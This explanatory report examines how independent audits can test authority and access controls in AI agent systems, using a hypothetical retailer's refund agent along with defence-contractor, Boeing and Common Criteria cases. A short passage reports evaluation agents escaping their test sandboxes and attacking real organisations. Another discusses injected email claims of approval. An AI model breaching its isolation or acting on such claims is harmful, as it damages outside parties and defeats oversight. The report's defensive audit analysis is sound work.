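# Independent Audits of Authority and Access Controls in AI Agent Systems

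## Agents, their authority and the question an audit answers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions such as looking things up, running code, sending messages and moving money. It can do these things only because somebody has given it access. A company's agent may hold credentials for the customer database, the payment system and the mail server, and the company will usually have controls meant to limit how the agent uses them. In an independent audit, people with no stake in the result examine whether those controls work.

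On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on adopting agents that it had written with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The announcement lists privilege escalation (an agent ending up with more access than anyone intended) and gaps in accountability among the new risks.

A hypothetical retailer uses a customer-service agent that can read order records and issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. A staff member must approve any larger refund first. Several copies of the agent run at once, and together they may refund no more than $5,000 a day. The agent also passes customers' emails to a second agent, which writes and sends the replies. Over one quarter, the system takes 40,000 actions and sends staff 1,200 approval requests, of which they refuse 60.

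### From a request to an effect

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has and observes the outcome. A single prompt to a language model does not involve this repeated cycle, so it is not an agent under this definition. The report uses "plan" as shorthand for producing output that people would call planning if a person had produced it, and the word does not imply human-like understanding.

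In the loop, the model only turns input into output. A surrounding program, the harness, translates that output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The harness can also stop at checkpoints for a person's approval. Further software, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness puts the message into the model's input, along with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request to read the order. The harness runs it against the order database and returns the record. The model then outputs a second request, for a refund of $45. Software outside the model checks the amount against the retailer's rules and forwards the request to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation. The customer then gets a message about the refund.

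The payment is the step the customer cares about. It is an *effect*, meaning a change in the outside world or a release of data. The message about the refund is only text. Either can occur without the other, so an auditor who reads only the conversation cannot tell whether money moved.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) takes the tool invocation as its unit of analysis. It defines a tool invocation as any request that comes through the model and makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. Reading an order and paying a refund both qualify. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

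The *enforcement point*, a descendant of the older "reference monitor", is the place outside the model where software checks a requested action and allows or blocks it. A line in the model's instructions that forbids refunds above $200 makes such requests less likely but cannot block them. If the payment gateway rejects every refund request above $200 that has no approval attached, the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

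### Authority and least privilege

Most of the terms for what an agent may do come from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent mechanisms. *Authority* is all the resources that a person or agent may use and all the effects that they may produce. A *permission* is a single rule that allows one kind of operation or access, such as reading order records. A *grant* is the part of a user's authority that they hand to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. The retailer's grant to its agent consists of access to orders, the power to refund, and the $200 and $5,000 conditions on that power. An *approval* is a person's explicit yes to one proposed action or to a wider grant, and a *refusal* is a no. *Delegation* means passing authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another.

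None of these terms describes what the agent is technically able to do. If the retailer's payment tool can also change a customer's bank details, so can the agent, although nobody decided that it should. Much of an auditor's work concerns differences between what an agent can do and what someone decided it should do.

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in layers. At the retailer, the customer makes a request, the company sets the policy, the refund agent interprets the request, the email agent does part of the work, and the payment and mail services carry out the final operations. The customer may ask for something that company policy forbids. In a well-formed system, authority can only shrink as it passes down the chain, so the email agent should not be able to issue refunds, even though the refund agent that gives it work can.

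The standard principle for deciding how much authority to give an agent is *least privilege*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The refund agent, for example, needs access to order records but not to payroll. If something goes wrong with the agent, for any reason, the harm is limited to what the agent could reach.

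For agents, though, it is hard to say what the job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Zhou and Zhang partly answer this question by showing that the permissions a task requires depend on the plan. They compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other pulls a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. If both reports are good enough, the second plan may need all of its permissions even though the task does not. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should first look for a plan that does the job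 well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the grant already includes every permission the plan requires. It should propose a wider grant, propose a more modest result or ask the user a question only if it finds no such plan.

An auditor cannot establish least privilege by showing that the agent used every permission it held, because a less intrusive plan might have used fewer. There may also be no single best plan. One plan may need sensitive local files while another discloses data to a supplier, and which is worse depends on the organisation's policy.

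### Why one permission does not settle the next

In Zhou and Zhang's example, a report-writing assistant crosses four boundaries. It needs access to the source to read the records, and permission to disclose the inputs to a hosted service before using it. It also needs authority to share the draft with a second agent for review. Finally, delivery must satisfy the conditions on content, recipient and approval. Valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an assistant with access to a document is not necessarily allowed to send it.

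The retailer has the same problem on a small scale. Its refund agent is allowed to read an order that includes a home address. If it passes the order to the email agent along with a customer's message, it discloses the order to that agent, and the reply releases data outside the company. If someone writes from an unfamiliar email address to ask where the parcel went, the refund agent is allowed to read the order and perhaps to pass it on, but nobody has authorized it to tell a stranger where the customer lives.

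Restrictions can also be lost between components that each work correctly. In another of Zhou and Zhang's cases, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records exactly that. The system then issues the agent a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly finds the credential valid and would deliver the same summary to Bob. An auditor who tested the policy and the mail service separately would pass both.

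Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that request is allowed for that purpose. Surapani and colleagues connect the agent's position to an old fault called the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own access for someone who was never entitled to the result. The refund agent could become a confused deputy because it holds the retailer's payment credential and takes requests from the public.

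### What makes agents harder than ordinary software

In a conventional program, developers fix the possible sequences of calls in code, which a reviewer can read beforehand. An agent assembles its sequence from text at run time. It may find a resource or switch tools only after seeing an intermediate result, so whoever grants its permissions must leave room for discovery while still limiting what the agent can do next. Two customers with the same complaint may trigger different sequences of actions. Tracing one refund from end to end therefore gives the retailer's auditor weaker evidence about the quarter's other actions than it would if a fixed script had produced them all.

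Customers' emails reach the model through the same input as the retailer's instructions, and they can change what the model does next. Zhou and Zhang propose separating information that counts as evidence from sources that have a right to decide. A trusted directory that supplies Alice's address settles a choice within the authority already granted, while a retrieved document that asks for a copy to be sent to Bob proposes a new disclosure. Forcing the source into a narrow format does not solve this problem. Even a one-word "yes" to the question of whether a draft is approved for release can let confidential data out if the source had no authority to answer. Likewise, an email to the retailer that mentions a manager's approval is only a claim that the approval exists, and the refund should wait for the approval itself.

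An agent's authority can also change while the outcome of an earlier action is unknown. Suppose staff approve a $600 refund in the morning, but the request to the payment service times out. At noon the missing parcel turns up and staff withdraw the approval. This can block another attempt, but staff still don't know whether the first one went through. Ordinary distributed systems guard against double payment by giving each operation a fixed identifier, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might split the refund in two or switch to another tool, and the new requests would not match the old identifier.

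Shared limits fail in a related way. Suppose the retailer's agents have refunded $4,800 of a $5,000 daily limit. Two copies each see $200 remaining, and each refunds $150. Each refund fits within the remaining amount, but together they bring the day's total to $5,100. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

### The audit and the auditor

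*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for gathering records and other information and judging objectively how far a system fulfils specified requirements. The definition comes from the 2004 edition of an international vocabulary standard, which a 2020 edition has since replaced. The specified requirements are the audit's *criteria*. According to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), they may come from sources such as a published standard, the law or the organisation's own policies, though choosing criteria that suit an agent system is a separate problem.

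The same vocabulary classifies assessors by their relation to the thing assessed. A first party provides it, a second party has an interest in it as a user, and a third party is independent of both. An organization's label can change with its role. If the retailer bought its agent from a software company, the retailer is a second party when it tests the product before signing, and a first party when it assures its own customers that the refund system is sound. The retailer's internal audit department is also a first party, however conscientious it is. A second party has good reason to test the product carefully, since it will bear some of the harm from a failure, but it tests for its own purposes, and an assessment that satisfies one buyer may be of little use to anyone else.

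*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. In the audits it proposes, the auditor does both and evaluates the system against relevant standards. A system can fail to meet a standard even when the claim made about it is true. Suppose the retailer claims that its agent never makes a single refund above $200 without approval, and payment records confirm this. If the applicable standard requires approval once refunds on any one order exceed $200 in total, the system still fails if the agent has twice refunded $150 on the same order without approval.

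Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies that develop the most advanced models, so it doesn't cover the retailer, which only deploys one. They say an audit of such a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. That seems too strong for access controls, because a limit at the payment gateway works or fails regardless of which model the agent uses. The claim is more convincing for anything that depends on the model's own behaviour, such as whether it accurately describes a refund to the person who must approve it.

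The FRC's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), the British regulator's standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, also distinguishes engagements by who measures the subject against the criteria. In an *attestation engagement*, someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, and the practitioner concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement. In a *direct engagement*, the practitioner does the measuring. *Attestation vs direct reporting*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, describes attestation as the more common form. ICAEW adds that, for companies that run services on behalf of others, an assurance provider would find it difficult to report on controls about which management had asserted nothing, partly because readers could not tell which controls were in scope. In an attestation engagement, the retailer would write down what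 its controls are and what they achieve before anyone checked them. This is a useful discipline, but it also lets the retailer choose which claims to include.

The retailer would presumably like to say that no refund its staff refused ever reached a customer. To test that, an auditor has to find out whether the agent later paid any of the 60 refused refunds in smaller amounts or through another tool. The auditor also has to check whether every refund above $200 appears among the 1,200 requests, and whether each of the 1,140 approvals led to the refund staff had agreed to, once and for the right sum. An auditor cannot answer these questions from the approval log alone, and the retailer's own software wrote that log.

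## Why a designer's own assessment is weak evidence

Suppose the retailer answers these questions itself and announces that every control on its refund system passed. The engineers who built the controls tested them carefully, and the announcement is accurate. An insurer or business partner still learns less from it than they might think. The engineers tested only for the failures they had thought of, and they chose which parts of the system to test. The company chose which results to publish, and everyone involved gained from a pass. These are separate weaknesses, and all except the last can do damage even when everyone acts in good faith.

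### Where the weakness comes from

The retailer's engineers think of a refund as money going back to a card, so they put the $200 limit on card payments. Suppose the agent can also issue store credit, through a tool that another team added later. The engineers test the limit with a hundred card refunds over $200, the payment gateway blocks them all, and the engineers accurately report a perfect score. They overlooked store credit in the tests for the same reason they overlooked it in the control, so running ten times as many tests would not help. An outsider also has blind spots, but there is less reason to expect them to be the same as the engineers'.

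A designer can also limit the scope of a test for innocent reasons. The retailer might test its refund agent but not its email agent, because a supplier runs the email agent and the retailer's engineers can't inspect it. That is a sensible use of a testing budget, but a reader told that "the refund system" passed will probably assume the test covered the emails customers receive. The problem grows when several companies contribute to one agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes it for platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The platform company cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model, so each can assess its own part honestly without anyone assessing the whole agent.

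Selective publication often starts as ordinary engineering. When a test fails, engineers change the control and repeat the test until it passes, then report only the last run. The control may well be better as a result, but a reader cannot tell how many attempts it took, or whether the final change fixed the fault or only satisfied the test. Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some findings private, since a published weakness can help an attacker. Outside assessors do not automatically solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers who give assessors access to non-public information can still substantially influence the scope and timing of the assessment and what anyone publishes about it.

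Designers also have an interest in their system passing. This does the most damage when it leads someone to report a result they know is wrong. Bad faith is not always clear-cut, because an engineer with a deadline may settle every borderline case in the company's favour and sincerely believe each judgement. Penalties for false statements may deter dishonest reports, but they do not prevent an assessment from omitting a store-credit tool that nobody remembered.

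### How far a pass should change a belief

How much a pass tells anyone depends on how often sound controls pass the assessment compared with unsound ones. The *likelihood ratio* expresses this:

LR = P(pass | control is sound) / P(pass | control is unsound)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the control is sound after a pass equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the pass carries no information.

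Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a control is sound, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the designer's own assessment passes 98% of sound controls and 80% of unsound ones, a sound control is about 1.2 times as likely to pass as an unsound one (0.98/0.80). A pass therefore raises the odds to 2.86 and the reader's belief to about 74%. If an independent test passes 95% of sound controls and 25% of unsound ones, the ratio is 3.8, and a pass raises the reader's belief from 70% to about 90%.

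The two assessments pass sound controls at almost the same rate. They differ mainly in how often they pass unsound ones, and every weakness described above makes self-assessment more likely to do so. On these numbers, it would take seven self-assessed passes in a row to provide as much evidence as one independent pass, even if the self-assessments' errors were independent of each other. If the same engineers repeat the same tests, the second pass may add no evidence.

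Selective publication can weaken even a good test. Suppose an auditee commissions the independent test three times and publishes only a pass, if it gets one. If the three results are independent of each other, an unsound control has a 58% chance of producing at least one pass, up from 25% with a single test. A reader who knows this should raise their belief that the control is sound from 70% to only about 80%, while a reader who doesn't know would raise it to 90% and be overconfident.

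A designer's report that its own control failed is much more informative than a report that it passed, because designers have little reason to announce failures that did not happen. If a designer does report a failure, the reader's confidence in the control should fall from 70% to about 19%, close to the 13% that would follow if an independent auditor had found the failure.

This comparison depends on the outside assessor passing only 25% of unsound controls. An outside assessor who passes 80% of them gives no better evidence than the designer does. Independence removes some reasons an assessor might miss a fault, but it doesn't guarantee that the assessor will find it, and some outside auditors paid by the companies they audit have failed badly.

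### Defence contractors and their own security scores

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has spent years learning how far it can rely on its suppliers' claims about their own security. Many suppliers hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs protecting. Their contracts require them to implement NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements that cover matters such as how users log in and what each user can access.

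The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) has the most detailed findings. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with DoD contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the work involved no controlled unclassified information, or the information was kept on government systems. They assessed the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them. The report also covers a tenth contractor, which the auditors revisited from an earlier audit. Of the ten, seven did not enforce strong passwords, six did not protect information on removable media such as USB drives, and three did not apply least privilege. The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying any of these controls before or after they awarded a contract.

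Most of the firms' explanations suggest that they thought their choices were reasonable. One gave every user the same access because some employees did several jobs. Another thought its strong physical security made a second login factor unnecessary. A third locked accounts after three wrong passwords but, to spare its help desk, allowed three more attempts every 25 minutes, so attempts were in effect unlimited. This firm could have ticked the box for account lockout on a checklist, but someone would have to examine what the lockout did in practice to find the problem, as with an approval step that looks sound on inspection.

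The auditors did not choose the nine firms at random, so their results cannot give a failure rate for all 12,075 firms. A deficiency in one control also does not mean that a firm's security was unsound overall, and part of the disagreement was about the criteria. The standard requires sessions to lock after a period of inactivity but does not specify how long, so a firm that chose 60 minutes could argue that it complied. The department's deputy chief information officer rejected the auditors' recommendation of a 15-minute limit. These firms had accepted contracts that required the controls, which is a weaker commitment than signing a statement that each control was in place. The audit does establish that every firm the auditors examined had basic gaps despite a contractual promise that nobody was checking.

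In 2020 the US Department of Defense wrote its doubt about self-assessment into its rules for scoring suppliers. A supplier scores 110 if it has implemented all 110 requirements, and loses points for each one it has not. DoD (2020) gives a supplier's own assessment a confidence level of "Low", "because it is a self-generated score". Confidence rises to medium when government staff review the supplier's documents and discuss them with the supplier. DIBCAC (2020), the department's assessment centre for contractors, describes the high level as adding "over-the-shoulder" validation to everything in the lower levels.

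Recent surveys suggest that the low rating was fair. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported in August 2026 that 63% of surveyed contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment said they had passed at the first attempt. More than a third did not report a first-time pass, although 97% of those assessed had used outside help to prepare and all had presumably thought they were ready. In another survey that MeriTalk covered, 96% of respondents were confident that their self-attested score would stand up to review, but only 60% said they had a current score on file. A study by the security company CyberSheath found less confidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, self-assessed scores reached a record high while contractors' confidence in their accuracy fell by 24 percentage points. These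 surveys rely on what firms say about themselves, and the companies behind them may have services to sell, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it introduced in 2020 and revised in 2021. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), the rollout began with self-assessments in November 2025 and was to add certification for applicable contracts a year later. Accredited outside assessors would have done much of the certifying for suppliers that handle the protected information. The department suspended this second phase on 13 July 2026. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove the third-party requirements from contracts, and the pause was still in force when small suppliers testified to Congress on 18 November, as MeriTalk reported in *Small Defense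 Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Suppliers must still meet the security requirements and assess their own compliance.

The department attributed its suspension of certification to cost and paperwork, not to any finding that self-assessments were accurate. Suppliers had also complained of long waits for an audit, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). The head of a five-person company told Congress that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix anything that would prevent a pass. But MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* also gives the government estimates that the department cited, which are $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar,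 self-assessment still costs about two-thirds as much. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also objected that compliance is a check at one point in time and does not equal security, which is a fair criticism but applies to self-assessments too.

While outside certification is on hold, enforcement has to rely more on the threat of legal action. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that they had claimed payment between 2018 and 2024 while knowing that they did not meet their cybersecurity obligations. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists inaccurate assessments among the allegations and notes that the government did not point to any particular breach. Such liability makes a knowingly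 false pass more expensive, but it does much less to correct a firm that sincerely believes its score. In this case, the alleged conduct also went on for more than six years before the settlement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator formally makes the designer's assessment part of its own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may delegate parts of an aircraft's certification to the manufacturer's employees, who then act on the FAA's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

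Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds to an unwanted activation of MCAS, an automated flight-control function on the 737 MAX. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the September 2020 final report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee. At least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of this result, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the responding employees with delegated FAA authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

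All four weaknesses appear in this one programme, and most of them do not depend on anyone lying. The four-second assumption was ordinary for a design, and assessing a function in pieces is a common way to divide up work. The test result is harder to excuse, because an unfavourable finding did not reach the people who needed it.

One disaster is not enough to show that delegation usually fails. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended keeping delegation. The FAA could hardly do all the work itself, and manufacturers' engineers often know more than the regulator's. But delegation only works if the regulator understands enough to notice when something is missing. The transportation department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments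 of MCAS until after the first crash.

### AI developers' reports on their own agents

People outside the company often have no assessment of an AI agent to weigh. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including chat assistants that can use tools, browser agents and platforms for business workflows. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the same project, also found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety.

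When developers do publish, they often cover less than a buyer needs. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The controls on an agent's authority are mostly outside the model, so even a careful report on the model may leave them out. One business platform, HubSpot's Breeze, had undergone a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but its published material included neither the methods nor the results.

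An index of public documents cannot show that a company never tested its agents. Staufer and colleagues did no testing of their own. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some of the others may have excellent private results, but a customer cannot distinguish them from companies with poor results or none.

When AI developers test how well their models can attack computer systems, they use environments that are supposed to have no route to real targets. Two developers disclosed in 2026 that this isolation had failed, although their staff had every reason to get it right. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it published a technical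 report in August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents going back to April.

Neither company stood to gain from a test environment that leaked, so bad faith is a poor explanation. The designers were wrong about a boundary they had set up themselves, and in OpenAI's case the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it. The two cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because the number of similar environments that did not leak is unknown. The disclosures are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

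### What self-assessment is good for

Designers know things that an outsider may never find out. The retailer's engineers know which tool they added in a hurry and which check they copied from an older system without fully understanding it. An auditor who has three weeks and a folder of documents could easily pass a control that those engineers would fail. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a badly informed outsider may pass more unsound controls than an honest designer would.

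The engineers also work on the system every day, so they can rerun their tests whenever they change a prompt, a tool or the model, whereas an annual auditor may report on a system that has since changed. They already have the logs and credentials, so they don't have to negotiate for access. They can also fix what they find. If they notice the store-credit gap while designing the tool, the repair might take an hour. After launch, it could mean recovering money from customers and rebuilding a service that other teams now depend on. In most systems, engineers probably find most faults long before an outside auditor could.

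Outside audits should therefore supplement self-assessment, not replace it. The retailer's engineers should test before release, after every change and continuously between audits. Where a failure would be small and easy to reverse, their own assessment may be enough, and CMMC accepted self-assessment for suppliers with less sensitive information. Self-assessment is not enough when a failure would cause serious loss to people outside the company who cannot check its claims.

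An auditor can also use the engineers' work. If the retailer hands over its whole test history, including failures, the auditor can see what the engineers worried about, repeat a few tests to check whether the record is reliable, and spend most of the remaining time on what the engineers never tried.

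## How access-control products are evaluated before use

The retailer might buy its payment gateway from a software company instead of building one. A pass in the company's own tests would then be weak evidence, because the company designed the product, and the retailer's staff probably couldn't test it well enough to make up for that. Governments had the same problem when they began buying shared computers, so they had outsiders examine security products before anyone relied on them.

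### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained why this was unsafe. The operating system was supposed to keep users' data apart, but most of it ran with unlimited privileges, so a mistake almost anywhere could expose everything to a user who knew how to program. Operating systems already had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it was virtually impossible to validate such a system.

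He proposed putting the access checks in one place, called a *reference monitor*. It compares each attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device with what the program's user is allowed to do. It also checks the kind of use, since someone who is allowed to read a file may not be allowed to change it.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this checking. It must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct. The retailer's $200 limit fails the first requirement if it covers card refunds but not store credit. It fails the second if the agent holds a credential that can edit the limit, and it probably fails the third if the rule is spread over forty services that call one another.

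Anderson equated "small enough" with provably correct, a very demanding standard. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years.

Even a proven monitor enforces only the authorizations someone has recorded. If the retailer types $2,000 instead of $200, the monitor will let the agent refund $2,000.

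### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense turned these ideas into a grading system, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Most people called it the Orange Book, after the cover of the August 1983 version (Schafer, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*). The grades ran from D, for systems that failed to meet any higher class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

Evaluators examined more at each higher class. For the C classes, the manufacturer supplied its test records, manuals for users and administrators, and a description of its approach to protection. From B1 up, the evaluators also analysed the source code and received a statement of the security policy the system was meant to enforce. B2 added a formal mathematical model of that policy and a search for covert channels, which are ways of leaking data through side effects such as timing. B3 was the first class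 to require that a system meet all three of Anderson's requirements.

The Orange Book also included guidelines on how hard evaluators should try to break the system. Evaluators were to devise at least five tests of their own for a C-class system, 15 for a B-class system and 25 for an A1 system.

A1 required no security features beyond those of B3, but it gave buyers more reason to believe that those features worked. The manufacturer had to produce a formal specification of the design and show that the system matched it. According to the National Academies, the manufacturer also had to manage changes more strictly and deliver the system to customers by a secure procedure.

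Each class in the scheme specified both a product's features and how closely it was examined, so a buyer who wanted a simple product examined very closely had no suitable class. The scheme also suited military secrecy and large central computers better than commercial networks. The National Academies regarded the book as "only an interim stage" because of its shortcomings.

### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

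In the 1990s the US, Canada and several European countries merged their evaluation schemes into the Common Criteria, which separates what a product does from how closely someone has examined it. Common Criteria (2022) is the first major revision since 2017.

If the company that sells the payment gateway wants a certificate, it starts by looking for a *protection profile*, a document that sets security requirements for a whole type of product. Government agencies or groups of buyers and vendors usually write these. A profile lists the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the functions it must have.

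The vendor then writes a *security target* for its product. The target identifies the exact version and configuration under evaluation and lists the vendor's security claims, which may include a claim that the product conforms to a profile. Some national schemes allow a vendor to write a target without a profile. The vendor also gathers the evidence, such as design documents and test records.

Next, the vendor hires a laboratory licensed by its national scheme. The laboratory checks that the security target makes sense before it examines the product. It then reads the documents, repeats some of the vendor's tests, runs its own and looks for vulnerabilities. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides for developers from the testing laboratory atsec, explains that a separate methodology sets the minimum work evaluators must do.

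A national body such as Germany's BSI reviews the laboratory's work and can send it back with questions. If the body is satisfied, it issues the certificate and a public report. About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates. Since 2014 they have limited recognition to evaluations against jointly written profiles and to the two lowest assurance levels.

The laboratory evaluates the product against the vendor's own security target. If the gateway's target covers only card refunds, the laboratory can test it thoroughly and certify it without considering store credit.

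### What the assurance levels measure

A Common Criteria certificate often carries an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. ISO/IEC (2022) defines each level as a fixed set of assurance requirements, which determine what the vendor must supply and what the evaluator must do with it. The levels run from "functionally tested" (EAL1) to "formally verified design and tested" (EAL7) (ISO/IEC, 2023).

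| Level | Official name | Main additions to what the evaluator receives | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Description of the product's interfaces, user guidance | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Outline of the design, the vendor's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, evidence about security where the vendor develops the product | Basic |
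| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code, design of individual modules | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a more precise notation, evidence that the code is well structured | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal specification of the interfaces and design, with proofs that they correspond | High |

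A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that evaluators examined a product more rigorously, though buyers often take it to mean stronger security. For example, one gateway might enforce only a limit on each refund and be certified at EAL5, while another also enforces daily and per-order limits but is certified at EAL2. The second may protect the retailer better despite its lower level.

The depth of an evaluation and the strength of the product are partly linked, because evaluators at higher evaluation assurance levels (EALs) must also consider more capable attackers. An EAL5 pass should therefore raise a buyer's confidence more than an EAL2 pass does, but only in the claims made in the security target.

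### Cryptographic modules

The payment gateway would contain a cryptographic module, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. The US and Canada validate these modules under a narrower scheme. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an accredited independent laboratory tests the module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's submission before validating the module. More than 1,000 validated modules are active.

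The current US standard is FIPS 140-3. It takes its requirements and testing rules from two international standards, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. A vendor chooses its module's boundaries and which of four security levels to aim for, but cannot write its own requirements. Unlike EALs, these levels grade the protection itself. For example, a hardware module at level 2 must show signs if someone has tampered with it, while one at level 3 must erase its keys if someone opens its cover.

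US federal agencies that need cryptography must use a validated module, because NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted. A validation normally lasts five years. If the programme revokes it, agencies must stop using the module.

### Where certificates have misled

In 1995 Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating under the Orange Book for a configuration with no network connection. Many customers bought it to run networks, so the rating did not cover the way they used it, a mismatch known here as the *evaluated-configuration problem*. Careful vendors can narrow the gap, as Microsoft did when it obtained a C2 rating for a later version that included networking. But any setting a customer changes can widen it again, depending largely on who makes the change. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) includes the usual assumption that administrators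 always follow the policies in the security target.

A security target can also leave out the threat that customers face. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, against a US government profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile, and that any attempts to breach security would be casual or accidental. But customers were connecting Windows 2000 to the internet, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm infected Windows 2000 and Windows XP computers around the world.

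The government had written that profile, so Microsoft did not invent the mild threat. Defenders of the Common Criteria also point out that targets and profiles are public, so buyers can read what a certificate covers, though probably few do. A more convincing reply is that the US scheme now requires a product to match an approved profile exactly, which also specifies the tests. This removes most of the vendor's freedom to choose an easy target, but a new kind of product has to wait until someone writes a profile for it.

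The vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which may worry about losing the next contract if it finds too many faults. In 2008, Saar Drimer and two Cambridge colleagues reported that two widely used payment-card terminals did not adequately protect card details and PINs, although both had passed the industry's approval process. The British banks' trade association had described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria. A laboratory had examined them, but the national scheme had not checked its work or certified the terminals.

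Laboratories also miss faults when they do carry out the review. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed a weakness in the cryptographic library of Infineon's security chips. By his count it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, including the most demanding kinds of vulnerability analysis. An attacker would have needed specialised equipment and physical access to a device, so the practical danger was limited. Nothing in the case suggests that the laboratories were dishonest. They may have overlooked the same problem as the designer, in which case the later evaluations added little evidence that the chips were secure.

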